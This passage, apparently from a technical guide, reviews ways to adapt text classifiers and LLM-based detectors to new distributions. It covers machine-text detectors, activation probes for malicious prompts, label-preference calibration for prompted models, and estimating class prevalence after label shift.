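| Held-out domain | Original | Adapted | Combined |
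|---|---|---|---|
| cmv | 0.866 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| eli5 | 0.662 | 0.484 | 0.636 |
| hswag | 0.602 | 0.584 | 0.660 |
| roct | 0.374 | 0.446 | 0.532 |
| sci_gen | 0.720 | 0.694 | 0.768 |
| squad | 0.692 | 0.720 | 0.788 |
| tldr | 0.626 | 0.718 | 0.750 |
| wp | 0.552 | 0.738 | 0.832 |
| xsum | 0.274 | 0.448 | 0.420 |
| yelp | 0.508 | 0.548 | 0.624 |
| Average | 0.588 | 0.625 | 0.690 |

Adaptation alone lowered recall on three domains: eli5 (answers to questions on Reddit), hswag (everyday scenes) and sci_gen (scientific writing). Recall on eli5 fell by 18 points. Shen and colleagues write that the combined detector beats the original on all ten domains, which is true of AUROC but not of recall on eli5.

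The original detector is almost always near-certain, so w is almost always at least 0.9. Combining the scores still helps, because the adapted score mainly reorders texts that the original detector scores almost the same. Suppose a human text has p = 0.999 and a = 0.1, and a machine-written text has p = 0.998 and a = 0.9. The original detector ranks the human text higher, but the combined scores are 0.9972 and 0.9976, so the machine-written text now ranks higher.

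The combined score barely reduces the overconfidence, though. By the formula, a text with p of at least 0.95 has a combined score of at least 0.855, so a threshold of 0.5 would still flag the same 60% of human texts. The method improves the ranking, but the developer still needs a new threshold for the target, and ten human texts are far too few to set one for a 1% false-positive rate.

The average of 0.690 is probably somewhat optimistic because Shen and colleagues chose the way of combining the scores that gave the best results among those they tried. The best fixed mix of the two detectors reached 0.636, and weighting by the adapted detector's confidence gave 0.497. These experiments used a single training seed.

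They repeated the test on HC3, which contains answers written by people and by ChatGPT to the same kinds of questions. The detector trained on MAGE already had an average recall of 0.896. Adaptation alone lowered it to 0.860, mainly because recall on general knowledge questions fell from 0.888 to 0.642. The combined detector reached 0.921. Using 5, 20 or 50 labels per class instead of 10 made hardly any difference. Shen and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the trained starting point. They did not test that starting point without target labels, so it is unclear whether even the first few are necessary.

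Ordinary fine-tuning on target labels gave a much larger gain in another of their tests. A classifier trained on FAID's theses and abstracts sorted essays from an English exam into human-written, machine-written and mixed with 72.7% accuracy. Further training on the benchmark's validation set of such essays raised accuracy to 91.5%. If a developer can collect a proper set of labels from the target, ordinary fine-tuning is the simpler option to try first.

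### Reading the same model differently

Developers who use probes can also change where a probe reads the LLM's activations, or process the activations before the probe reads them. Neither method needs labels from the target distribution.

David and Fomin compared several texts added after the user's message to find out why a classification instruction there helps a probe. One tells the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. Another has the same form but uses the meaningless labels A and B. A third tells the model to read the message carefully, and a fourth states that the ocean covers most of the planet.

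The table shows the average change relative to a probe without added text, over nine datasets that were each left out of training in turn. Each cell gives the change in AUROC, then the change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate, both in points.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the ocean | −0.1 / – | +0.1 / – | +1.3 / – |
| Read carefully | −0.4 / −9.1 | +0.8 / +4.7 | +0.6 / +17.3 |
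| Classify as A or B | +3.6 / −8.4 | +1.2 / +4.2 | +2.7 / +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 / +19.6 | +0.6 / +4.5 | +3.2 / +24.2 |

The meaningless labels work about as well as the real ones for AUROC, so the form of the instruction matters more than its content by that measure. But the real labels can greatly improve recall at a strict threshold. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, the A/B instruction raised the Llama probe's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.90 but cut its recall from 24% to 5%. With the real labels, AUROC was 0.91 and recall was 45%. David and Fomin therefore recommend naming the real classes.

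The gain also depends on the model and the dataset. Qwen's probe already had an AUROC of about 0.94 without added text, so it had less room to improve. Across the models, the largest gains came on datasets where the original probe had done worst. Some results got worse. With the real labels, the Llama probe's AUROC on jayavibhav fell from 0.954 to 0.935.

Adding any text moves the point at which the probe reads the model, and this alone can help. The classification instructions had a higher AUROC than the instruction to read carefully in 38 of 52 comparisons. For probes that combine all tokens, the particular text often mattered little. A MultiMax probe on Gemma rose from 0.908 to 0.953 with the fact about the ocean and to 0.954 with the real labels. A developer should therefore test a neutral text of the same length before crediting the instruction.

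For each source of attacks, David and Fomin also computed the direction in activation space from the average benign prompt to the average malicious one. On Gemma, the average cosine similarity between these directions was only 0.18. Adding a classification instruction raised the similarity to 0.90, so a direction learned from some sources separated the classes much better on another. This explains the result for Gemma but not for Llama, where the directions already transferred well without added text and AUROC still rose by almost 4 points.

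All the datasets consist of chat messages, so the results may not carry over to agent records or long documents. The same approach does help with typos. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), reading the probe after an added text closed 95% of the gap caused by typos. The remaining loss was 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 points after training on texts with typos.

A second approach keeps the text as it is and limits which parts of the activations the probe can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) splits the activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. A search that used target labels found a useful set of 8 to 15 components. With only these components, a probe trained on source data did almost as well as one trained on target data. An LLM that judged the components without target labels found only part of this set.

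Whitening needs neither target labels nor a choice of directions. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that a regularised linear probe prefers directions in which the activations vary a lot. Let λ(k) be the variance along direction k, and v(k) the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of one. The usual penalty on large weights is then proportional to

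Σ v(k)² / λ(k).

For the same v(k), a direction with a variance of 100 incurs a hundredth of the penalty of one with a variance of 1. If a shortcut causes large differences in the activations, the probe will therefore tend to use it. Whitening removes this bias toward high-variance directions by rescaling the activations so that every λ(k) is 1.

Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on an image benchmark in which birds usually appear against a matching background. Holstege and colleagues found that it made no significant difference with BERT on MultiNLI, whether they used it alone or before last-layer retraining. They suggest this is because negation words may not be a high-variance feature and may help identify the right answer. Whitening is easy to try because it takes little compute, but there is no good evidence yet that it helps with text.

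*Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) detects machine-written text by running each text through an LLM with fixed weights and adding the same learned vector to every token's activations at a middle layer. The later layers process the changed activations. The detector averages the resulting activations over the last layers and tokens, and compares this average with the average direction for each class. Training uses 512 pairs of human and machine-written texts.

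The method, trained on texts by Claude Instant and tested on texts by Google's PaLM, had a recall of 92.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 27.0% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. When the two sources were swapped, RoBERTa had the higher recall, at 99.7% compared with 94.5%. The training and test texts came from the same four domains, so these results don't show whether steering would prevent the false alarms that Shen and colleagues found on unfamiliar human writing.

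The choice of LLM matters even more for this method than for David and Fomin's. In Liang and Li's comparison, recall at the same false-positive rate was 99% with Llama-3.1-8B but 31% with Mistral-7B, and neither model size nor age explained the differences. A developer would have to compare several LLMs on text from a source left out of training.

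## Correcting a prompted model's preference for certain labels

A prompted classifier has no training step to improve, and it may favour one label regardless of the text. A model that favours "complaint" flags too many of the bank's messages, even if it ranks them well. When the ranking is good, the problem is much like a misplaced threshold, and most remedies amount to moving the threshold.

Researchers call these remedies calibration, but they are meant to stop the model from favouring a label, not to make a score of 0.9 mean a 90% chance of being correct. They may raise or lower the calibration error.

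### Where the preference comes from

Prompts often include a few labelled examples, a method called in-context learning. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that the answers of GPT-3, an early LLM, depended heavily on those examples. Reordering the same four movie reviews in the prompt moved accuracy on SST-2 from 54.3% to 93.4%.

GPT-3 tended to repeat whichever label was most frequent among the examples in the prompt. It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, sometimes strongly enough to outweigh frequency. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the smallest GPT-3 model tested answered "negative" almost 90% of the time. It also preferred labels that are common words in pretraining text. On DBPedia, a balanced dataset of 14 topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

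A label's length also affects how often the model picks it. The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 greatly over-predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" when sorting questions by topic.

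Newer models do not always lean the same way as GPT-3. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5 models shifted away from the most recent label. Word frequency is also an unreliable guide. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026), models that gave nearly every text the same label chose the more common word in only 7 of 14 cases. Developers therefore have to measure label preference with the specific model and prompt they use.

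### Checking for a preference

The simplest check for a label preference compares each label's share of the predictions with its true share in a small labelled sample. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, asked LLMs whether short extracts from computer logs showed a fault. Half of the extracts did. Without examples in the prompt, Mistral-Small flagged between 98.7% and 100% of extracts on three of the four log collections. Its F1 on those three was 0.67 to 0.72, little better than the 0.67 from flagging everything.

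The comparison has to be separate for each source. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 51.8% of all extracts, almost exactly the right share, but it flagged 92.0% of those in one collection and 11.3% of those in another.

A few hundred labeled examples are enough to detect a strong preference. Suppose the bank tests the classifier on 100 complaints and 100 other messages, and it wrongly flags 30 of the others and misses 10 complaints. It has then predicted "complaint" 120 times, an excess of 20. If each of the 40 errors were equally likely to be a false flag or a miss, the standard deviation of the excess would be √40, or about 6, so an excess of 20 is very unlikely to be chance.

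Such an excess may come from the label itself or from harmless messages that look like complaints. Permuting the labels helps to distinguish these causes. Suppose the model is meant to answer A if a message is a complaint and B if it is not, and it answers A 65% of the time. The developer then swaps the letters in the prompt and runs the same messages again. If A still makes up 65% of answers, the model prefers the letter A. If B now makes up 65%, the model is mistaking too many messages for complaints, and the definition in the prompt may need work.

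Running the sample with the examples in several orders likewise shows whether their order affects the predicted shares. Averaging each text's scores over the orders, or over both assignments of the letters, cancels much of the preference but multiplies the number of LLM calls.

### Dividing by the score on an empty input

Zhao and colleagues introduced contextual calibration, which measures the preference by giving the model nothing to classify. The developer keeps the prompt and its examples but puts "N/A" in place of the text. The corrected score for label y is

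p(y | text, prompt) / p(y | "N/A", prompt),

and the classifier picks the label with the highest corrected score. In one of their prompts, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. A review that scores 0.58 for "positive" then gets 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "negative", so its label changes. In practice Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores of three inputs: "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string.

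The method assumes that an unbiased model would score all labels equally on an empty input, and that a model's preference on that input is the same on real texts. It raised accuracy by up to 30 points on GPT-2 and GPT-3, but both assumptions can fail. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan et al., 2023) gives the example of tasks with two texts, such as deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If both slots contain "N/A", the model has good reason to favour "yes" because the texts match. The correction then lowers the score for "yes" on every real pair.

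The correction can make a classifier much worse. In *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied contextual calibration to classifying tweets as hateful or harmless, with eight examples in the prompt. Three models each scored a macro-F1 of 27.89 in all five runs, the score a classifier gets by giving every tweet the same label. Mistral-7B had scored 59.55 without the correction. Iqbal and colleagues also found that correcting with an empty input can lower macro-F1 by many points.

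### Labels of several words

Contextual calibration can fail almost completely when labels differ in length. A long label may have a tiny probability on an empty input, and dividing by that probability can make the label's corrected score very large regardless of the text being classified.

Taking the nth root of the probability of a label with n tokens removes the direct penalty for length, but it introduces another preference. Once a model has written "Business &", the word "Finance" is nearly certain, and such predictable endings raise the average. Normalised contextual calibration, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose, therefore does both steps:

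corrected score = p(y | text, prompt)^(1/n) / p(y | empty input, prompt)^(1/n).

It still assumes that an empty input should give all labels the same score, but applies that assumption to whole labels of comparable scale. The table shows macro-F1 in percent for Llama 3.1 8B with five examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | Classes | No correction | Length only | Empty input only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
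| AG News | 4 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 42.3 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 38.2 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 1.0 | 92.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 5.3 | 67.7 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 0.1 | 59.5 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 55.9 | 64.1 | 1.0 | 73.1 |
| Average of all eight datasets | – | 54.2 | 54.7 | 15.4 | 63.5 |

The gains are largest when the five examples in the prompt leave out most classes. On Banking77, at least 72 of the 77 customer intents have no example, so the model probably strongly favors the few labels that appear in the prompt. On AG News and SST-5, where the examples can cover every class, the correction made results worse. The correction still helped a larger model, raising the average for Llama 3.1 70B from 56.5 to 64.5.

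The method needs the probability of each token in every label. Many commercial interfaces return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the method cannot be used through them for a task like CLINC150.

### Dividing by the average over a batch

Batch calibration uses real texts instead of an empty input. Zhou and colleagues average each label's score over a batch of M unlabelled texts and divide by that average:

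corrected score = p(y | text, prompt) / [(1/M) × Σ p(y | text i, prompt)].

This is the prior-ratio rule with the average score as the old prior and equal class frequencies as the new one. It adds no LLM calls, and it had the best average over 13 tasks with two of Google's PaLM 2 models. It assumes that an unbiased model's average score would be the same for every label, which is reasonable only if the classes are about equally common in the batch.

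With two classes, the correction moves the threshold for labeling a text "complaint" from 0.5 to the batch's average complaint score.

Suppose a prompted model is biased towards the label "complaint" and gives every real complaint a score of 0.85. Of the other messages, 20% score 0.55, 40% score 0.45 and 40% score 0.10. The table compares two batches of 100 messages.

| | 50 complaints, 50 others | 5 complaints, 95 others |
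|---|---|---|
| Average complaint score | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Others wrongly flagged at 0.5 | 10 | 19 |
| Others wrongly flagged after correction | 0 | 57 |
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 90% | 81% |
| Accuracy after correction | 100% | 43% |

In the balanced batch, the new threshold of 0.59 lies between the two classes and every label is right. In the other batch, the average is low because complaints are rare, but the formula lowers the threshold to 0.36 as if the model preferred "other". Messages that score 0.45 then count as complaints, and precision falls from 21% to 8%.

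The correction would also harm a model with no label preference. If 5% of messages were complaints and the model's scores were perfectly calibrated, the scores would average 0.05, so the correction would flag every message scoring above 0.05 as a complaint. The average score alone doesn't show whether the model is biased or complaints are really rare.

A running average has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimate as batches arrive, with

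new average = (n × old average + average of the latest batch) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of earlier batches. More traffic makes this estimate steadier, but if 95% of the traffic belongs to one class, it settles on the wrong value. The bank could instead compute the average once, on a labelled sample with equal numbers of each class. A threshold of 0.59 would classify both batches in the table perfectly.

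Batch calibration does not always help, even on balanced data. Gundem and colleagues tested it on AG News, which has four equally common topics, and with eight examples it lowered Llama-2-7B's macro-F1 from 74.6 to 63.8. Patel and colleagues tested 24 configurations, each combining a model, a log collection and a type of prompt. Half the extracts showed a fault, and they counted a configuration as degenerate if it flagged under 15% or over 85% of them. Without correction, 11 configurations were degenerate, compared with 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration.

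Very uneven scores might explain that result, though Patel and colleagues do not test this. If 90 of 100 extracts score 0.99 and the other ten score 0.10, the average is 0.90, and a threshold at the average still flags the 90 high-scoring extracts.

### Learning the correction from labelled examples

The corrections so far mostly shift the scores by a fixed amount for each label. A shift can't help if the model ranks texts the wrong way round. Supervised Calibration, the method of Gundem and colleagues, also learns how much weight the model's scores deserve. For each class c it takes the log-odds against a reference class,

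m(c) = log [p(c | text, prompt) / p(reference | text, prompt)],

and replaces them with

w(c) × m(c) + b(c).

Contextual and batch calibration fix the slope w at 1 and choose only the intercept b. If w is fitted too, a value near zero makes the classifier nearly ignore the model's scores for that class, and a negative value reverses them. Both approaches assume that a linear function is enough to map the model's log-odds to the true ones.

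The method needs no labels beyond those in the prompt. It puts some of the examples in the prompt, has the model classify the rest, and repeats this with many subsets and orders. It then fits w and b to the results by logistic regression. To limit overfitting, it penalises corrected scores that change with the choice of examples, and keeps them close to the original scores when the model already does well.

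The table shows average macro-F1 over nine datasets, with eight examples and five runs.

| Model | No correction | Contextual | Batch | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 47.0 | 53.9 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 60.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 | 68.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.9 | 53.7 | 60.2 | 72.8 |

On SST-5, this correction raised Qwen's accuracy from 24% to 44%, while the other corrections reached about 25%. Gundem and colleagues attribute the gain to reversing the model's scores. But the slope for "negative" against "very negative" was −0.19, so the correction mostly discarded the model's scores for those two classes and reversed them only slightly.

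Supervised Calibration had the best average but not the best result on every dataset. On Subj, where the classes are objective and subjective sentences, Qwen scored 70.9 with it and 76.9 with batch calibration. With only four examples, Qwen's average accuracy was 70.6% with Supervised Calibration and 74.7% with batch calibration. Fitting so many parameters to so few examples also makes the results less stable. Qwen's macro-F1 on a set of emotional tweets was 57.1, with a standard deviation of 19.3. The method is also slow if it averages over several subsets of the examples. With eight examples and six subsets of each size, 256 texts took 260 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for the simpler corrections.

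Some prompted classifiers retrieve different examples for every text, usually the labelled ones most similar to it. Each text then has its own prompt, and the preference may change with it. Surprise Calibration, by Tan and colleagues, estimates the preference from the examples themselves. As the model processes the prompt, it computes a probability for each example's label just before it reaches that label. The surprise of example j is

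−log p(label j | text j, earlier examples).

Tan and colleagues found that a surprising example in the prompt tends to push the model's later answers towards that example's label, whether positive or negative. For each example, their method records a vector of the log-probabilities of every class, with the sign reversed for the correct one. A small recurrent network processes these vectors in order and outputs an adjustment a(y) for each label, and the corrected score is log p(y | text, prompt) + a(y). The method assumes that surprise captures how the examples shift the model. Training the network requires labelled texts beyond those in the prompt.

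The table shows accuracy in percent with three retrieved examples, first for Qwen2.5-3B and then for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Dataset and task | 3B: none | 3B: batch | 3B: surprise | 7B: none | 7B: batch | 7B: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 89.7 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| MNLI, entailment | 66.8 | 72.4 | 76.3 | 67.0 | 75.0 | 81.2 |
| RTE, entailment | 75.8 | 82.7 | 84.5 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
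| QNLI, answers to questions | 72.7 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 68.0 | 67.4 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 67.8 | 73.9 |
| WiC, word meanings | 57.1 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 62.9 | 63.5 | 62.9 |
| YouTube, spam | 86.5 | 86.7 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| AIGA, AI-written abstracts | 76.4 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
| Average | 74.1 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 81.0 |

The method beats batch calibration by about 2 points on average, but batch calibration uses no labels. A simpler correction that also learned from labelled data averaged 76.8% and 79.6%, which is 1.9 and 1.3 points behind. Most of the gain over no correction comes from MNLI, RTE, MRPC and the detection tasks, so it is worth checking whether the model favours certain labels before training anything.

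### Label collapse in diffusion language models

Most LLMs write text from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps. Guo and Yuan tested whether diffusion models have the same label preferences by comparing three from the LLaDA family with two left-to-right LLMs, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Every prompt contained labelled examples and no instruction, with equal numbers of each label whenever the number of examples was even.

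One experiment used the same texts with 20 different pairs of label words, such as "positive" and "negative", "safe" and "unsafe", or "circle" and "square". All five models often collapsed, giving almost every text the same label. With eight alternating examples, all five answered "circle" every time. On "positive" and "negative", the natural labels for movie reviews, four of the five answered "positive" for 88% to 91% of a balanced set. Only "strong" and "weak" worked for every model.

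Reordering the examples could change which label the models favoured without removing the strong preference. When examples labelled "ancient" and "modern" alternated, three of the five models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. When all the "ancient" examples came first, all five answered "modern" at least 83% of the time.

Guo and Yuan warn that accuracy alone does not reveal a collapse, because a model that scores 50% on a balanced test could be either guessing or repeating one word. They also look at the log-odds of the two label words, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. Average log-odds above 3 or below −3 identified collapsed conditions with a precision of 92.5% and a recall of 84.7%.

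The table shows how often each correction repaired a collapse when applied to scores from a single pass. The two-label tests used eight examples, and the four-label tests used news topics and two other diffusion models.

| Correction | Two labels | Four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 16 of 45 | 49 of 894 |
| Batch calibration | 45 of 45 | 824 of 894 |
| Length-normalised scores | 0 of 15 | – |

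Batch calibration restored balance in all 45 conditions, but it would usually do so even if the scores contained no information, because subtracting the average log-odds centres the scores on zero and makes roughly half the answers positive. Accuracy is a more useful measure, and it recovered in 36 of the 45. On three new pairs of label words, batch calibration restored balance in all 298 collapsed conditions and accuracy in 207. All the two-label tests had equal numbers of each class, the case in which batch calibration works best.

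Contextual calibration repaired 6 of 26 collapsed conditions on the diffusion models, compared with 10 of 19 on the two ordinary LLMs. Applying it at every step while a diffusion model filled in its answer repaired only 4 of 96 conditions, though not all 96 had collapsed. One exception was the label pair "positive" and "negative" on the base LLaDA model, where the share of "positive" answers fell from 89% to 51%.

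A developer can classify texts using the scores from a single pass instead of generating an answer step by step, which may work better even without a correction. With "true" and "false" as labels in alternating examples, the chat version of LLaDA output "true" 69% to 99% of the time, while its single-pass scores classified 65% to 94% of the texts correctly.

### When balanced examples are enough

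The collapses happened with balanced examples, so balance alone does not always prevent them. But the prompts had no instruction, and many of the label words were unrelated to the task. Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?*, show how much an instruction can help. They varied the mix of labels among 10 to 50 examples, from all of one class to all of another, and counted how often F1 stayed within 10% of the model's best.

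With an instruction, Falcon-40B stayed in that range for 10 of 11 mixes on BoolQ and all 11 on RTE, both of which have two classes. Without an instruction, it did so for 6 mixes on BoolQ and 8 on RTE. On a set of tweets with three classes, it stayed in the range for only 8 of 15 mixes, even with an instruction. These are old models, but the pattern suggests that exact balance matters little for a two-class task with a clear instruction, and matters more as the number of classes grows.

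Balanced examples are probably enough if the prompt explains the task, the label words are natural, every class has an example, and the model predicts each class as often as it occurs in a labelled sample. Correcting further may then do harm, as it did on AG News and SST-5.

If the shares don't match and the classes are about equally common in use, batch calibration is an easy next step. If one class is rare or nobody knows how common it is, the developer needs labeled texts to distinguish the model's preference from the real imbalance. About a hundred per class are enough to set a threshold between two classes. Fixing poor ranking takes more, because the developer has to learn a new slope, fine-tune a model or find better examples.

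Retrieving labelled examples for each text can remove a label preference that a fixed correction leaves in place. In the log-score tests of Patel and colleagues, none of the eight configurations with retrieved examples was degenerate, compared with five of eight without examples and six of eight with two fixed examples. On one collection, retrieval also made the answers more accurate, raising F1 from 0.51–0.73 to at least 0.92. The longer prompts raised the cost of Claude Haiku 4.5 from $0.94 to $2.15 per 1,000 extracts. Some of the retrieved examples may have been near-copies of the test extracts, in which case the gain would be smaller on new kinds of fault.

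## Correcting for class frequencies that change after training

The prior-ratio rule can update a classifier's scores when class frequencies change, but only if the developer knows the new frequencies. The bank in the earlier example knew that complaints had risen from 10% to 40% of messages, but in practice it would have only new, unlabeled messages.

The obvious estimate is the share of messages that the classifier flags, which González and colleagues call classify and count. The classifier's errors tend to bias this estimate. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the bank's classifier flags 12.5% of messages before the outage and 35% after it. Counting flags overstates the share of complaints before the outage and understates it afterwards.

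Two better methods also work without target labels. Inverting the confusion matrix uses the classifier's known error rates, and expectation-maximisation uses its scores.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

Let π be the unknown prevalence in the target data, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. The classifier flags this share of the texts:

flagged = πR + (1 − π)F.

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged − F) / (R − F).

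If a classifier has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, and it flags 31% of texts, the share of positives, π, is (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 0.30. As a check, 1,000 texts would then include 300 positives. The classifier would flag 240 of those and 70 of the 700 negatives, for a total of 310, or 31%.

Epidemiologists know this formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLMs that grade the output of other LLMs. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in LLMs, uses it to correct for its LLM grader's mistakes.

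Lipton and colleagues extend the idea to many classes and call it black-box shift estimation. Let C(i, j) be the share of class j that the classifier labels i, measured on labelled source texts. Let u(i) be the share of target texts that it labels i. Under label shift,

u(i) = Σ C(i, j) q(j),

where the sum runs over the classes j and q(j) is the new frequency of class j. This gives one equation per class, and solving them together gives the new frequencies. Every class in the target data must also occur in the source data, and the matrix C must be invertible. It isn't if the classifier can't tell two classes apart at all.

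The method doesn't need scores, calibrated or not, so it suits a prompted classifier that returns only a label, as long as the developer has labelled source texts to measure C from.

The estimate can be noisy, because dividing by R − F magnifies every error. If the developer measures recall on 200 positives and the false-positive rate on 200 negatives, then runs the classifier on 1,000 target texts, the estimate of 30% has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Labelling 200 random target texts directly would give roughly the same standard error, but with this method the developer can reuse the same source labels each time the frequencies change.

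A weak classifier makes the noise much worse. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), R − F averaged 0.41 when an LLM judged which of two chatbot answers people preferred, but only 0.05 when it judged whether code was correct. A one-point error in the flagged share therefore moves the estimate by 2.4 points for the chatbot answers and by 20 points for the code. The error bound of Lipton and colleagues also grows quickly as the classifier gets worse at separating the classes. It shrinks with more source and target data, and it is looser when a class is rare in the source data.

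### When the error rates have changed

The formula uses the recall (R) and false-positive rate (F) from the source data. Suppose recall is still 0.8 on the target texts, but the false-positive rate has risen from 0.10 to 0.15 and the developer doesn't know.

| True prevalence | Texts flagged | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34.5% | 35% |
| 10% | 21.5% | 16% |
| 2% | 16.3% | 9% |

The error equals (1 − π) times the change in F, divided by the developer's assumed value of R − F. It is 5 to 7 percentage points in all three rows. That is tolerable when the true frequency is 30%, but at 2% the error is more than twice the true frequency, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

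Real changes in the false-positive rate can be much larger. Fomin's probe flagged 0.8% of the harmless Enron emails when its training data included that source and 17.4% when it didn't. Suppose a company assumed a false-positive rate of 0.8% and a recall of 70%, but the false-positive rate on its own mail was 17.4%. The formula would estimate that 24% of the mail was malicious even if none of it was.

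A fall in the false-positive rate can push the prevalence estimate below zero. At 2% prevalence and an actual false-positive rate of 0.05, the classifier flags 6.5% of texts, and the estimate is −5%. Black-box shift estimation replaces negative values with zero. The prior-ratio rule would then give the class a probability of zero for every text, so the classifier would never predict it.

For very rare classes, it is hard to measure the false-positive rate F precisely enough for the correction. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers an LLM that labels content for violations of a platform's rules. If 0.1% of items break a rule, and the LLM has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it labels about 0.19% of items as violations, nearly twice the true share. The formula removes this bias if both rates are known exactly. But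 a check of 1,000 non-violating items would find no false positives about 37% of the time, and the corrected estimate would then be 0.21%. If the check found two, the estimate would fall just below zero. When the false-positive rate is far below the measured prevalence, the paper therefore favors monitoring the two rates over continuous correction.

The correction is easier to trust when people have reviewed the classifier's output on the same data. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) estimated how many of 2,977 British police incident logs contained signs of each of four kinds of vulnerability. The fine-tuned LLM flagged too many logs, and most of the excess came from classifications it had marked as uncertain. Adjusting for the errors human reviewers found lowered all four estimates.

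If only the class frequencies differ, the labelled sample need not have the same class mix as the target data. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tested this in a simulation where one class made up 50% of the test data and between 25% and 75% of the labelled data. The corrected estimate stayed unbiased throughout. However, the simulation held the error rates fixed, which a developer can't assume in practice.

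### Expectation-maximisation

Counting labels discards information, because a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 both count as one flag. Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses the scores themselves. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed it for this problem in the same paper as the prior-ratio rule. It works as follows:

1. Start with the source frequencies as the estimate of the target frequencies.
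2. Update every target text's scores with the prior-ratio rule, using the current estimate.
3. Average the updated scores. This average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always updating the original scores, until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose half of the source texts were positive, and four target texts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Estimate used in the update | Updated scores | New estimate |
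|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.625 |
| 0.625 | 0.94, 0.87, 0.71, 0.29 | 0.704 |
| 0.704 | 0.96, 0.90, 0.78, 0.37 | 0.753 |

In the second round, the prior-ratio rule multiplies each text's odds by 0.625/0.375, or 1.67. That raises the average score, which raises the next estimate, and so on until the estimate settles at about 0.87.

This final value is the prevalence that makes the observed scores most likely. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that the likelihood is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one. The paper also points out that each round takes time proportional to the number of texts times the number of classes, and that nothing needs retraining.

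Four texts are far too few to establish a shift. Their scores are only about 1.5 times as likely at a prevalence of 0.87 as at 0.5, which is very weak evidence.

### Why the scores have to be calibrated

EM treats a score of 0.8 as meaning that 80% of source texts with that score were positive. If that is wrong, its estimate can be wrong even under pure label shift.

In this example, the source data is balanced, and half the texts have an 80% chance of being positive while the other half have a 20% chance. In the target data, 30% of texts are positive, so 38% are of the kind that had an 80% chance in the source. The table shows the prevalence EM converges to, given unlimited target text, for three classifiers that separate the two kinds perfectly but differ in the scores they assign to each.

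| Scores for the two kinds of text | EM estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.20 (calibrated) | 30% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 (overconfident) | 37% |
| 0.65 and 0.35 (underconfident) | 10% |

All three make the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5, so inverting the confusion matrix would give the correct 30% for each.

Underconfidence increases the error most here, as Iqbal and colleagues also found in a simulation with 150 classes. They measured error as the share of texts that would have to change class for the estimated frequencies to match the true ones. The average error was 0.069 with either calibrated or overconfident scores and 0.093 with underconfident ones. Keeping the old frequencies gave an error of 0.355, so estimating new ones was much better, even from underconfident scores.

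The usual repair is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

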